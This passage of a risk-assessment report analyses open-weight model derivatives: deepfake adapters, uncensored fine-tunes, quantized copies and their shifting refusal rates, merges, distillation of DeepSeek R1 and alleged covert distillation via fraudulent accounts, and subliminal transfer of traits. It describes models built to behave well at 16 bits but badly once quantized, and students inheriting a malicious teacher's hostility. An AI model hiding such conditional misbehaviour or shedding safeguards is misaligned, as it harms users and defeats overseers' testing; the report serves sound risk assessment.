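The number of models used to make sexual images is harder to estimate. About 15% of those with the celebrity tag were also tagged "sexy", and well under 1% were tagged "nude". But the hub's rules forbid sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders have a reason to leave such tags out. Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any images, for ethical reasons. The number of pictures that users have made is unknown, and one download could lead to none or to thousands.

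The timing of uploads gives some evidence that a base model's release matters. Uploads of models of real people jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out. By December they had reached almost 2,400 a month, and 44% of the Flux adapters uploaded to the hub that month depicted real people. Hobbyists already had Stable Diffusion, so an assessor using a post-AI baseline might have expected Flux to add little. Growing interest in the hub could explain part of the rise, but it would not obviously explain the jump in August.

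The ability to learn a new face was already in the released weights, as a defender of the "already in the weights" argument could point out. A thorough test before release would have found it, and a developer should run that test. But the test would not show how many people will become victims. An adapter usually depicts one person, so each new one can expose a new victim, whereas a second uncensored chatbot adds little because the first can serve every fraudster who wants one. The number of adapters is therefore evidence about the scale of the harm.

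The uploads are also concentrated among a few users. About 2,800 users had uploaded models of real people, and one of them had uploaded 975. Almost half had uploaded only one model. A hub could remove a good part of the supply by banning a few accounts, but that would not stop a person who trains a single adapter to target someone they know.

It is less clear whether specialised language models add risk. Lin and colleagues found 413 uncensored models whose descriptions mention offensive cybersecurity, and some companies publish whole series of such models. The descriptions show what the makers intended, but they are not evidence that the models are better at hacking than their parents. OpenAI's test gives reason to doubt that they are, because even specialised training by a leading laboratory hardly improved gpt-oss's hacking. In biology, some of the gain came from new skill, so a fine-tune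 in that field can add to what the released weights contain.

The distinction between removing refusals and adding knowledge matters more when a developer has filtered the training data. A developer can leave out hazardous documents so that the model never learns their contents, and Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable safeguards for open models. An attacker who removes a filtered model's refusals gains little, because the model lacks the dangerous knowledge. But training the model on the missing material would add knowledge that the release did not supply. Studies cited by Tse and colleagues suggest that filtered models resist such training far better than models whose developers tried to make them safe afterwards. OpenAI roughly halved the data from several biology-related sources for gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues saw no sign that this had lowered the model's performance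 in biology.

### Evidence of harm from text models

There is good evidence that people build services for illicit purposes on uncensored language models. Lin and colleagues examined 188 web applications that offered uncensored text and identified the models behind 65 of them. Of these, 52 used uncensored open models. Erotic role-play was the most common service, offered by 37 applications, and ten applications offered help with hacking or malicious code. The largest case they describe is a role-play service with over 14,000 active users, where people have reportedly shared prompts involving child sexual abuse. At least 183 accounts said in its chat forum that they had paid for membership.

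Lin and colleagues also collected 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found 32 that mentioned uncensored models. About 20 advertised applications. In the others, experienced users explained to newcomers how to set up their own uncensored model instead of paying for a criminal service. Such exchanges make published derivatives a concern, though they were a small share of the listings.

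Not all of these services depend on derivatives, either. Lin and colleagues define an uncensored model as one without proper safeguards, so the term includes original releases whose developers never trained them to refuse. The most downloaded "uncensored" model in their study, with nearly 20 million downloads, is one of these original releases, and so is an early open model that reportedly powered some of the first criminal chatbots. In such cases the harm comes directly from the released weights, so leaving out derivatives would not change the assessment.

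It is also uncertain what the operators would have done without uncensored models. Of the 52 applications, 37 also offered ordinary or closed models, such as GPT-4o. Some operators might have managed with jailbroken closed models, at greater cost and at the risk of losing their accounts. Others, particularly in sexual role-play, probably depend on a model that no provider can switch off.

These studies count models, services, advertisements and customers, but not victims or money lost. They also do not compare crime with and without uncensored models, which a marginal-risk estimate would need. 10a Labs' count of malicious GitHub applications has the same limits. For images, surveys cited by Hawkins and colleagues come closer to measuring victims. In one, 15% of American high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of somebody connected with their school. But such surveys do not identify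 the software used to make the images, so they cannot show how much of the harm came from adapters.

A lack of documented victims is only weak evidence that text derivatives are harmless. When someone misuses a closed model, the provider may notice and publish a report. Nobody keeps comparable records for a model on a private computer, and the victim of a scam email usually cannot tell whether a model wrote it, let alone which one. Offenders can also divide the work between models. Sokhansanj cites researchers who showed that an uncensored model could produce basic malware and that a more capable model with its safeguards intact could then refine it into ransomware. In a real attack, the company behind the second model might have a record of the refinement, but no one would have a record of the first step.

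## What do quantized copies and merges add?

Fine-tuning takes data, computing power and some skill. Quantizing or merging usually involves no training, so more people can do it. A quantized copy is normally a slightly worse version of an existing model, and it matters to a risk assessment mainly because it runs on cheaper hardware. A merge can combine abilities and behaviour from different models, which makes the merge hard to attribute to a particular release.

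### How rounding shrinks a model

A model's parameters are numbers such as 0.13. With 16 bits, a parameter can take about 65,000 different values, and with 4 bits only 16. A common way to quantize a model is to split its parameters into small groups and give each group its own scale. Suppose the parameters in one group run from −0.30 to 0.45. The software places 16 levels across that range, 0.05 apart, and rounds each parameter to the nearest level. It rounds 0.13 to 0.15, which is level 9 counting from 0, and stores only the 9 in the file. When the model runs, the computer turns the 9 back into 0.15, so the error of 0.02 remains.

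A 4-bit copy of a 70-billion-parameter model therefore takes up a quarter of the original's 140 GB (8 bits make one byte):

70 billion × 4 bits ÷ 8 = 35 GB

This is a minimum, because the file also stores the scale of every group. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, lists 4-bit formats that use 4.25 to 5 bits per parameter in total. At those rates the copy needs 37 to 44 GB, plus some working memory for the conversation.

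### What a 70-billion-parameter model costs to run

The H100, a widely used Nvidia chip for AI servers, has 80 GB of memory, so the original needs two and the 4-bit copy needs one. Actual rentals in mid-October cost $2.74 per chip per hour, and the median advertised offer was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The copy also fits on a 64 GB Nvidia desktop computer, which starts at $4,999, according to Kampman's *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline* (2026).

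| Version | Memory | Hardware | Price, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 140 GB | Two rented H100s | $5.48 to $7.06 an hour |
| Copy, 4 bits | 35 to 44 GB | One rented H100 | $2.74 to $3.53 an hour |
| Copy, 4 bits | 35 to 44 GB | Desktop computer with 64 GB | From $4,999 to buy |

Renting two H100s for ten hours costs about $55, so a fraudster who needs the model for an evening can afford to run the original. The price of the desktop computer would cover about 900 hours of rental, or 38 days of non-stop use. The quantized copy therefore matters most to people who want to run the model for months, or who don't want to depend on a hosting company that has their payment details and can close their account.

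The 4-bit copy is slightly too large for the 32 GB of memory on the RTX 5090, Nvidia's top graphics card for home users. The card once sold for under $2,000, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models* found prices starting at $6,599 in November 2026. Graphics card prices overall had risen 35% in three months, according to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026). Rising hardware prices can therefore reduce the number of people able to run a model after its release, although users can switch to a smaller model.

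### How much capability a copy loses

Models quantized to 8 bits lose very little performance. At 4 bits the loss is usually small, but it depends on the model and the rounding method. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) measured typical losses of 1 to 4% across both precisions, though some were larger, such as 7% for a small 4-bit Qwen model on a common-sense test.

More recently, *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) reported similar results for quantized models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The table gives average scores on six tests of mathematics, science, code and general reasoning, with the range across rounding methods.

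| Model | 16 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (4 billion parameters) | 72.5 | 61.2 to 73.2 | 45.7 to 67.1 |
| Qwen3-30B (30 billion parameters) | 74.8 | 74.1 to 77.3 | 64.4 to 74.7 |

No test had more than 100 questions, so the copies that beat the original probably did so by chance. At 4 bits, the larger model lost almost nothing with any method, while the smaller one lost 11 points with simple rounding but hardly anything with the better methods. At 3 bits, most methods seriously damaged the smaller model.

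Accuracy fell most on the hardest problems. On a mathematics competition, the small model's score fell from 76.7% to 50.0% with simple rounding at 4 bits, and to 20.0% with the worst method at 3 bits. Lian and colleagues suggest that small errors build up over many steps of reasoning. Breaking into a network also takes many dependent steps, so an assessor shouldn't assume that a copy keeps its hacking skills just because it does well on short questions. The quantized copies also tended to reason for longer, which offsets some of the saving from cheaper hardware. At 4 bits most methods added less than 15% to the length, but the output of two of the small model's 3-bit copies was nearly four times as long as the original's.

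Large models from well-resourced developers lose the least performance when quantized. The 4-bit version of A.X K2, a large Korean model, kept 99.0% of the 8-bit version's average score, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). Nvidia trained its own 4-bit version further to make up for the rounding from quantization, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that it kept 99.52% of the original's accuracy on the median benchmark.

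Some quantization methods degrade certain models, even fairly large ones. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) found that Google's Gemma3-27B lost around 20% of its performance with one popular method. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) found substantial losses on medical questions at 4 bits, which varied by model. But hubs often offer several copies of the same model, and a malicious user can pick a good one, so the best available copy is a better guide to risk than the average.

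Quantization also lets people run a larger and potentially better model on the same machine. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter model solved 80.0% of the tasks at 4 bits and 81.3% at 16 bits. The 4-bit copy needed roughly 6.5 GB, and it was more accurate, smaller and faster than a 4-billion-parameter model at 16 bits.

### What happens to refusals

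A quantized copy can keep its capability but refuse fewer harmful requests. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and format, using six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine combinations, the quality of ordinary answers held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the nine used GPTQ or AWQ, two methods that use sample text to decide how to round the model's weights. In the standard 4- to 8-bit formats for home computers, refusal rates changed by less than 3 percentage points when a language model judged the answers.

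Kaya found that refusals can also rise. Kaya looked for shifts in the overall compliance rate of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, because individual answers change easily. Even an 8-bit copy gave a different verdict on 3 to 10% of prompts, without any clear change in that rate.

A 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of 400 jailbreak prompts, compared with 45.0% for the original. It also refused more harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks, so it was not better at recognising harm. In a second test, the researcher supplied the first words of a compliant answer. A quantized copy of Qwen2.5-3B then produced harmful content in 24.2% of cases, compared with 18.0% for the original. An automated judge produced these two figures, and human labels suggested a larger increase. A third model showed no significant change in either test.

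Kaya added random errors as large as the rounding errors to test whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. Individual models shifted by a few points in either direction, but the average shift was almost zero. Reversing the actual rounding errors reversed the shift. The shift therefore depended on the particular pattern of rounding, and the number of bits did not predict it. A format commonly used at home, with 5 bits per parameter, shifted neither Llama nor Qwen.

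The two studies reach different results for Llama-3.2-3B, which refused 21 to 23 points less often in Kadadekar's GPTQ and AWQ copies. These results don't contradict each other, because the studies used different rounding methods and Kadadekar measured refusals of direct requests rather than jailbreaks. Neither study covers large models. For small models, testing the original is not enough to show how a particular copy will behave.

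These shifts matter little for determined misuse, because someone who wants a model without refusals can download an uncensored version. They matter more for users who download an ordinary copy and expect it to behave like the original, such as a school that runs a chatbot on its own computers. Kaya also cites research showing that someone can deliberately build a model that behaves well at 16 bits and badly once quantized. An assessor who tested only the 16-bit version would miss the bad behavior.

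### When a copy changes reach

A quantized copy lets many more people run a model when it makes the model small enough for common hardware, as when a 9-billion-parameter model moves from a powerful graphics card to an ordinary laptop. Compression makes less difference for the very largest models. A.X K2 needs 646 GB at 8 bits, or nine H100s, and 370 GB at 4 bits, or five H100s. The 4-bit copy saves a company money but is still too large to run on home hardware.

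A quantized copy adds almost nothing if the developer already ships a compact version of the same model. OpenAI published gpt-oss with most of its parameters at about 4 bits, so the smaller model needed only about 16 GB of memory at release. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one model in three official versions, which take up roughly 934, 469 and 274 GiB. Third-party copies of such models may be worse than the official ones. In a *QUASAR* (2026) comparison, Google's own 4-bit version of one of its models averaged 59.1 points, while simple rounding gave 54.0 and a more careful conversion 56.4.

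The official compact version still refuses harmful requests, though. A compact copy of an uncensored version gives home users something the developer did not ship. In 10a Labs' census, such copies outnumber the originals by more than two to one. These copies are also easy to predict. Kaya notes that people often make a 4-bit copy with a single command, so if one uploader doesn't make it, another probably will. An assessor can therefore work out a model's reach before release from the price of hardware that runs it at 4 bits.

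### How people merge models

The simplest way to merge models is to take a common ancestor and add the changes that each fine-tune made to it:

θ = θ₀ + Σ λᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ stands for the ancestor's parameters and θᵢ for those of fine-tune i. The difference θᵢ − θ₀ is what fine-tuning changed, and λᵢ sets how much of that change goes into the merge. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco et al., 2023) popularised this approach.

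Take a model with only two parameters, θ₀ = (1.0, 2.0). A fine-tune for mathematics has the parameters (1.4, 2.1), so its training changed them by (0.4, 0.1). A fine-tune for Japanese has (0.9, 2.6), a change of (−0.1, 0.6). With both λs at 0.5, the merge is:

(1.0, 2.0) + 0.5 × (0.4, 0.1) + 0.5 × (−0.1, 0.6) = (1.15, 2.35)

This is the plain average of the two fine-tunes. With both λs at 1, the merge keeps each change in full and equals (1.3, 2.7). The two fine-tunes change the first parameter in opposite directions, so both merges lose part of what the mathematics training did. More elaborate merging methods mostly try to reduce such conflicts.

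The arithmetic works only if the weight in a given position has the same role in each model. Horwitz and colleagues point out that reordering the neurons in a layer changes a model's list of weights but not its behaviour. If one model has two neurons with weights 5 and −5, and another has the same neurons in the opposite order, the models give identical answers, but their averaged weights are 0 and 0, which is useless. Separately trained models end up with different arrangements and often different numbers of parameters. Fine-tunes of one ancestor start from the same arrangement and usually stay close to it.

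Merging takes very little computation. The formula uses about six operations per parameter to merge two fine-tunes. By a common rule of thumb, training uses about the same number per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). Merging two models therefore takes about as much computation as training on one token, while even a small fine-tune may use ten million tokens.

### Skills and unsafe behaviour in a merge

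Merges often keep much of what their parents could do. Tamura, Yano and colleagues studied up to 2,934 public models in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) and found that knowing which models a model came from helped them predict its test scores. They note that simply averaging related models can sometimes preserve or even improve performance. Horwitz and colleagues found that merged language models had about 30% more influence, measured by their descendants' downloads, than comparable unmerged ones. This may only mean that people choose good models to merge.

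Hammoud and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, tested several popular merging methods and found that they passed on a parent model's unsafe behaviour along with its expertise. When they included safety examples in the data used to tune the merge, the merged model was both skilled and safe. People who merge models without checking for safety may well end up with an unsafe model.

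Merging can also make a model safer. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera et al., 2025) took models that had become less safe after fine-tuning on mathematics or medical questions and merged some of their layers with those of a safer model. This reduced harmful answers without much loss of skill. The two models tested are now old and had about 7 billion parameters each, so the size of the effect may be different in current models. Together, the two studies suggest that an assessor cannot infer a merge's safety from one parent alone.

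10a Labs reports that some people merge uncensored models with others to improve abilities such as reasoning. This can help when removing the safeguards has damaged a model. But Dombrowski and colleagues found that some ways of removing safeguards do almost no damage, so a skilled person could get a similar result by removing them from the more capable model. The merge then saves effort but probably doesn't increase the maximum capability that person could reach. It could increase that maximum if the parent models had learned different skills that are more dangerous together, and a developer who tests only fine-tunes of its own model would not find this out.

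Merges also make up only 4.4% of the repositories in 10a Labs' census, and most commonly involve Llama and Mistral bases. This share is low partly because two thirds of the census is compressed copies, some of which may be copies of merges. Counting only merges and original uncensored models, merges make up about 14%. Even so, an assessor with limited time would learn more from testing fine-tunes and their compressed copies.

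### A merge with two parents

A fine-tune or quantized copy usually has one immediate parent, so an assessor can ask whether it would exist without that parent's release. A merge has more than one parent, and the answer can differ for each. Suppose a security company releases a fine-tune that is good at finding software flaws, and a hobbyist publishes an uncensored fine-tune of the same base model. Suppose also that a third person merges them, and criminals use the result to harm 6,000 people a year.

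Whether removing one parent would have prevented this harm depends on whether the person who made the merge could have used something else:

| Could another model have taken the parent's place? | Harm prevented without the security fine-tune | Harm prevented without the uncensored fine-tune | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No, for either parent | 6,000 | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| Only for the uncensored fine-tune | 6,000 | 0 | 6,000 |
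| Yes, for both parents | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, each release was necessary, so adding up the two assessments counts every victim twice. An assessor of the base model could also attribute the same 6,000 victims to that release, since neither fine-tune would exist without it. In the last row, neither release made a difference by itself, so nobody's assessment includes the harm, although 6,000 people still suffer it. Each subtraction is correct, but the results don't add up to the actual harm. Casper and colleagues make the related point that open models often pass through many hands in several countries, which makes it harder to determine who is accountable for harm.

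The order of publication makes this harder. If the security company published first, its assessor could only guess that somebody would later merge the model with an uncensored one. When the hobbyist then published the uncensored fine-tune, an assessor comparing the world with and without it could attribute all 6,000 victims to the hobbyist, because the security fine-tune was already available. If the hobbyist had published first, an assessor using the same method could have attributed them all to the company.

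For merges that involve an uncensored parent, the middle row is probably the most realistic. Uncensored models are largely interchangeable, so removing one would rarely stop anyone. A fine-tune with an unusual and dangerous skill is harder to replace, so its developer would have more reason to consider possible merges before release than the developer of another uncensored model.

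## What happens when an open model's outputs train other open models?

Unlike merging, distillation does not require the models to share an ancestor, because the student imitates the teacher's answers and does not use its weights. An open release can therefore improve other developers' models, including models they published before the teacher existed.

### How distillation works

A university group that wants a small model to be good at physics would start by collecting perhaps 100,000 questions. It would have the teacher answer each question several times, since answers vary between attempts. Then it would discard answers that disagree with a known solution, are garbled, or are in the wrong language. Finally, it would train the student to reproduce the remaining answers.

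In the most common version, the student learns from the text alone. Training adjusts the student's weights to lower this loss:

L(text) = −Σₜ log p_S(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t in the teacher's answer, and p_S is the probability the student assigns to that token given the prompt and the earlier tokens in the answer. The loss is low when the student is likely to generate the same answer.

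Before it writes each token, the teacher computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them. A second version of distillation trains the student on all these probabilities:

L(probabilities) = −Σₜ Σᵥ p_T(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) log p_S(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The inner sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and p_T is the teacher's probability for it.

Suppose the answer so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%, while the student gives them 60%, 30% and 10%. If the teacher writes "Canberra", the text loss at this position is −ln 0.6, or 0.51, and training pushes the student towards 100% for Canberra. The probability loss is 0.60 and falls to its minimum of 0.38 when the student matches the teacher's probabilities, so the student also learns which wrong answers are more plausible.

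Anyone who runs an open model can read the probability it assigns to every possible next token. An API usually returns only the text, or at most the probabilities of a few likely tokens, so training a student model on the full set requires the teacher's weights. This training is simple only when both models split text into the same tokens, and models from different developers usually don't.

### The DeepSeek-R1 students

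In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open model with 671 billion parameters that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It also released six student models built from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models. DeepSeek had access to R1's output probabilities but trained the students on text (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*).

The training set had 804,745 samples: about 395,000 on mathematics, 211,000 on programming, 178,000 on general tasks such as writing and translation, and 20,500 on science and logic. For the reasoning tasks, the team used an unfinished version of R1 to generate several answers to each prompt and kept only the correct ones. It also dropped answers that mixed languages or were hard to read. The average sample had about 5,400 tokens, for a total of 4.3 billion, and the computing for this data cost about $10,000.

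The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved on its first attempt. AIME is an American school mathematics competition, GPQA Diamond is the hardest subset of the GPQA science questions, and LiveCodeBench consists of programming contest problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student from Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
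| Student from Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student from Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student from Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student from Llama, 8 billion | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Student from Llama, 70 billion | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| R1 itself | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The students were much weaker before this training. Guo and colleagues state that every student beat the ordinary chat version of the model it came from. Alibaba's previous 7-billion-parameter mathematics model solved 7.9% of the AIME problems, while the student of that size solved 55.5%. The largest student started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which scored 50.5% on GPQA Diamond according to Meta's model card, and the student scored 65.2%. The test conditions differed, but probably not by enough to explain a gain of nearly 15 points.

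Meta had released that Llama model in December 2024, about six weeks before R1. Meta could not have tested what the model would do after training on R1's answers, because those answers were not yet available. The model gained the ability later, through another company's work, and Meta could not take the model back. A malicious fine-tuning test has the same limitation. It can show how capable a model becomes with the training data available at the time, but the model's maximum capability also depends on teacher models that appear later.

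To test whether the small models could have learned to reason this well without a teacher, the team trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for more than 10,000 steps, rewarding it for correct answers. It solved 47.0% of the AIME problems, against 72.6% for the student made from the same base model. Distillation was also cheap. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter and token, two to three passes over the data take up to 5.4 × 10²¹ operations for the 70-billion-parameter student. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need 2,500 to 3,800 hours. At the $2 an hour that the team assumes for its chips, that costs $5,000 to $8,000.

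*Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) recorded a dispute over whether students trained on a teacher model's outputs gained ability or only picked up the teacher's style. A better style would not have raised the students' AIME scores, because AIME answers are whole numbers.

The gains were uneven, though. The smallest student solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o but scored 16 points lower on science questions. Worked solutions seem to teach problem-solving methods more readily than facts, and a small model can store fewer facts. Hazardous work in biology depends heavily on specialist knowledge, so a jump in mathematics scores doesn't imply an equal jump in danger. But only about 1% of the training samples were science questions, and data focused on one field might produce larger gains there.

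None of the six students matched R1, which anyone could already download, so they added no capability for a user with a rack of server chips. They mattered because they could run on smaller hardware. At 4 bits per parameter, R1 needs about 336 GB of memory, while the 8-billion-parameter student needs about 4 GB and can run on a laptop. Quantizing a 16-bit model to 4 bits makes it four times smaller. This student is more than 80 times smaller than R1 at the same precision, and it scores about 30 points lower on AIME.

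### Public datasets of teacher outputs

A developer can train a student model without running the teacher if someone has published the teacher's answers. Within weeks of R1's release, Hugging Face's Open-R1 project published a dataset of about 220,000 mathematics problems with solutions generated by R1. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) built a larger public set of 1.2 million questions and answers and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on it. That student beat DeepSeek's own 7-billion-parameter student by 15 to 21 percentage points on three tests of mathematics, code and science.

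Their teacher was QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba with about a twentieth of R1's parameters. They also tried R1 but found that QwQ-32B was the better teacher, even though R1 scores higher on most tests. A model's own test scores therefore don't reliably show how much it can improve other models. To measure that, an assessor would have to train a student model on its outputs and test the student.

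A dataset of a model's outputs also remains usable after the model is withdrawn. If DeepSeek had somehow withdrawn R1, developers could still have used its published solutions to train the next Llama or Qwen model.

### Accusations over closed teachers

Developers can distil closed models too. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, three Chinese developers of open-weight models, of training on Claude's outputs. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, and it alleges that the companies used resellers who spread the requests over large networks of accounts.

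Some of the prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. Such reasoning is valuable for training, and closed services tend to withhold it. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

The later figures are much larger. They appear in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, which draws on a report Anthropic published in September.

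| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |

OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in February, and on 30 September it accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Three US security agencies had named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory on 8 September, and said that such campaigns had targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

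The companies have said little in public. In June, Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The accused firms had not yet responded as of 20 July, according to a Ukrainian report, *Китайці стверджують, що не крали іноземні ШІ технології* (Сизов, 2026).

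China's Commerce Ministry, replying for the accused Chinese companies, called the American claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Anthropic also calls distillation a legitimate method and says leading developers routinely distil their own models. The two sides disagree about whether the Chinese companies copied American models covertly and without permission.

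In its R1 paper, DeepSeek responded to an older suspicion by denying that it had deliberately included answers from OpenAI's models in the training data for R1's base model. Guo and colleagues wrote that this data came only from ordinary web pages and e-books, though some of the pages contained a significant number of such answers. Their statement covers only the base model's training data, so it has no bearing on the traffic that Anthropic reported later.

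Several outside experts also objected after US officials accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 on stolen technology. They pointed to a lack of evidence, and some credited the model's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

Anthropic's claim that large-scale extraction took place is fairly credible. It says it matched account data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and that other companies saw the same actors on their platforms. But Anthropic holds the logs, competes with the accused and campaigns for export controls on chips, so outsiders should check its account. How much the extraction improved the Chinese models is far less certain. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are almost 190 times the number of samples used to train the six R1 students, but an exchange may be a single step in a long task, and nobody outside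 Alibaba knows how many were used for training.

If even part of this is true, it affects the choice of baseline. An assessor who compares an open release with API-only access to the same model cannot assume that the API version would have no effect on other open models. Some of its capability would probably reach them through distillation, though later and in a weaker form.

### What an open teacher changes

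Open and closed teachers differ in several ways that matter to someone who wants to train a student.

| | Closed teacher | Open teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | A price per token | Hardware or rental, or nothing if a public dataset exists |
| Terms of use | Usually forbid training competing models | Vary; R1's MIT licence allows it |
| Detection | The provider can spot patterns and ban accounts | Nobody sees what happens on private hardware |
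| Probabilities | None, or a few per token | All of them |
| Written reasoning | Often hidden or summarised | Complete |

Cost matters least for a large company. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, buying R1's 4.3 billion tokens of training text would cost $43,000, while DeepSeek spent about $10,000 on computing. Running an open teacher also costs money, since DeepSeek's instructions for R1 are written for 16 server chips. The best-known students were trained without access to the teacher's probabilities, though that access looks like a decisive advantage in theory.

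Terms of use and detection matter more, and they deter some users more than others. A company willing to work through thousands of fake accounts can use a closed teacher despite the ban, but a university that respects contracts can't, and a small criminal group would risk exposing itself to a provider that keeps records. An open teacher removes these obstacles for the university and the criminal group.

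R1's release probably made capable open student models available sooner, but it wasn't strictly necessary for them. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with answers from a closed Google model, which at the time displayed its reasoning. This produced a strong reasoning model, and replacing Google's answers with R1's produced a somewhat better one. Without R1, Qwen's users would have had much of the same ability that winter from another source.

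Closed teachers may since have become poorer substitutes for open ones. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90 to 99%, according to EconoTimes. These are the company's own early results, and distillers may adapt. If the results hold up, students will depend more on open teachers. However, there are many more open teachers than in early 2025, so a new one adds only what it can teach better than existing ones. That is probably little for most releases, but it could be a great deal for the first open model with a new and dangerous skill, because every compatible use of its outputs would start from that release.

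### Whether students inherit refusals

A student model will refuse requests only if its training text contains refusals or if it could already refuse before distillation. A developer who filters the training text to keep only correct solutions to mathematics and coding problems is left with almost no refusals in it.

The R1 students show how much the starting model can matter. Their reasoning samples came from a version of R1 that had not yet had its final harmlessness training, and DeepSeek gave the students no such training. Five of the six started from base models, which had not had a chat model's safety training. The sixth, the 70-billion-parameter student, started from a Llama model that Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) found that this student, as released, refused almost all harmful test requests.

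In Sokhansanj's tests, by contrast, the DeepSeek distillation complied with unsafe requests far more often than the other unmodified models did. Both results can be right, because the requests differed. But together they mean that evaluators can't infer a student model's refusal rate from its teacher's, or from that of another student in the same family.

Part of a teacher model's safety also comes from separate software. DeepSeek runs R1 behind a filter that reviews risky conversations. On six public safety tests, R1 averaged 95.0% with the filter and 85.9% without it, according to Guo and colleagues. The filter is not passed on to student models trained on R1's outputs, and it is not included when someone downloads R1.

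Anthropic argues that models distilled without permission are unlikely to keep its safeguards. This is consistent with how distillation works, especially where the prompts were mostly about coding and tool use, but Anthropic presents it as an expectation and cites no tests of the distilled models. Developers can also add safety training after distillation, and whether the finished model refuses harmful requests depends at least as much on that choice as on the teacher model.

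Training on the outputs of safeguarded models can increase a student model's hazardous capability, even when those outputs look harmless. Filtering dangerous text out of the training data therefore may not prevent the student from becoming more dangerous.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can pass on a preference through seemingly unrelated data. They instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded everything except the numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the fine-tuned copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

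They repeated the experiment with a teacher that fine-tuning had made malicious, and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The student still gave harmful or hostile answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions, compared with below 1% for students of well-behaved teachers.

The effect largely vanished when teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers carried no hidden message that any reader could decode. Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Let teacher and student start from the same weights, and let fine-tuning move the teacher's weights by a small amount Δθ_T. If the student then takes one small training step towards the teacher's outputs, on any prompts at all, its own change Δθ_S satisfies

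Δθ_S · Δθ_T ≥ 0

When a student learns to imitate the teacher's numbers, its weights never move against the change that fine-tuning made to the teacher's weights, and they usually move partly in the same direction. The student therefore also picks up some of the other effects of that fine-tuning.

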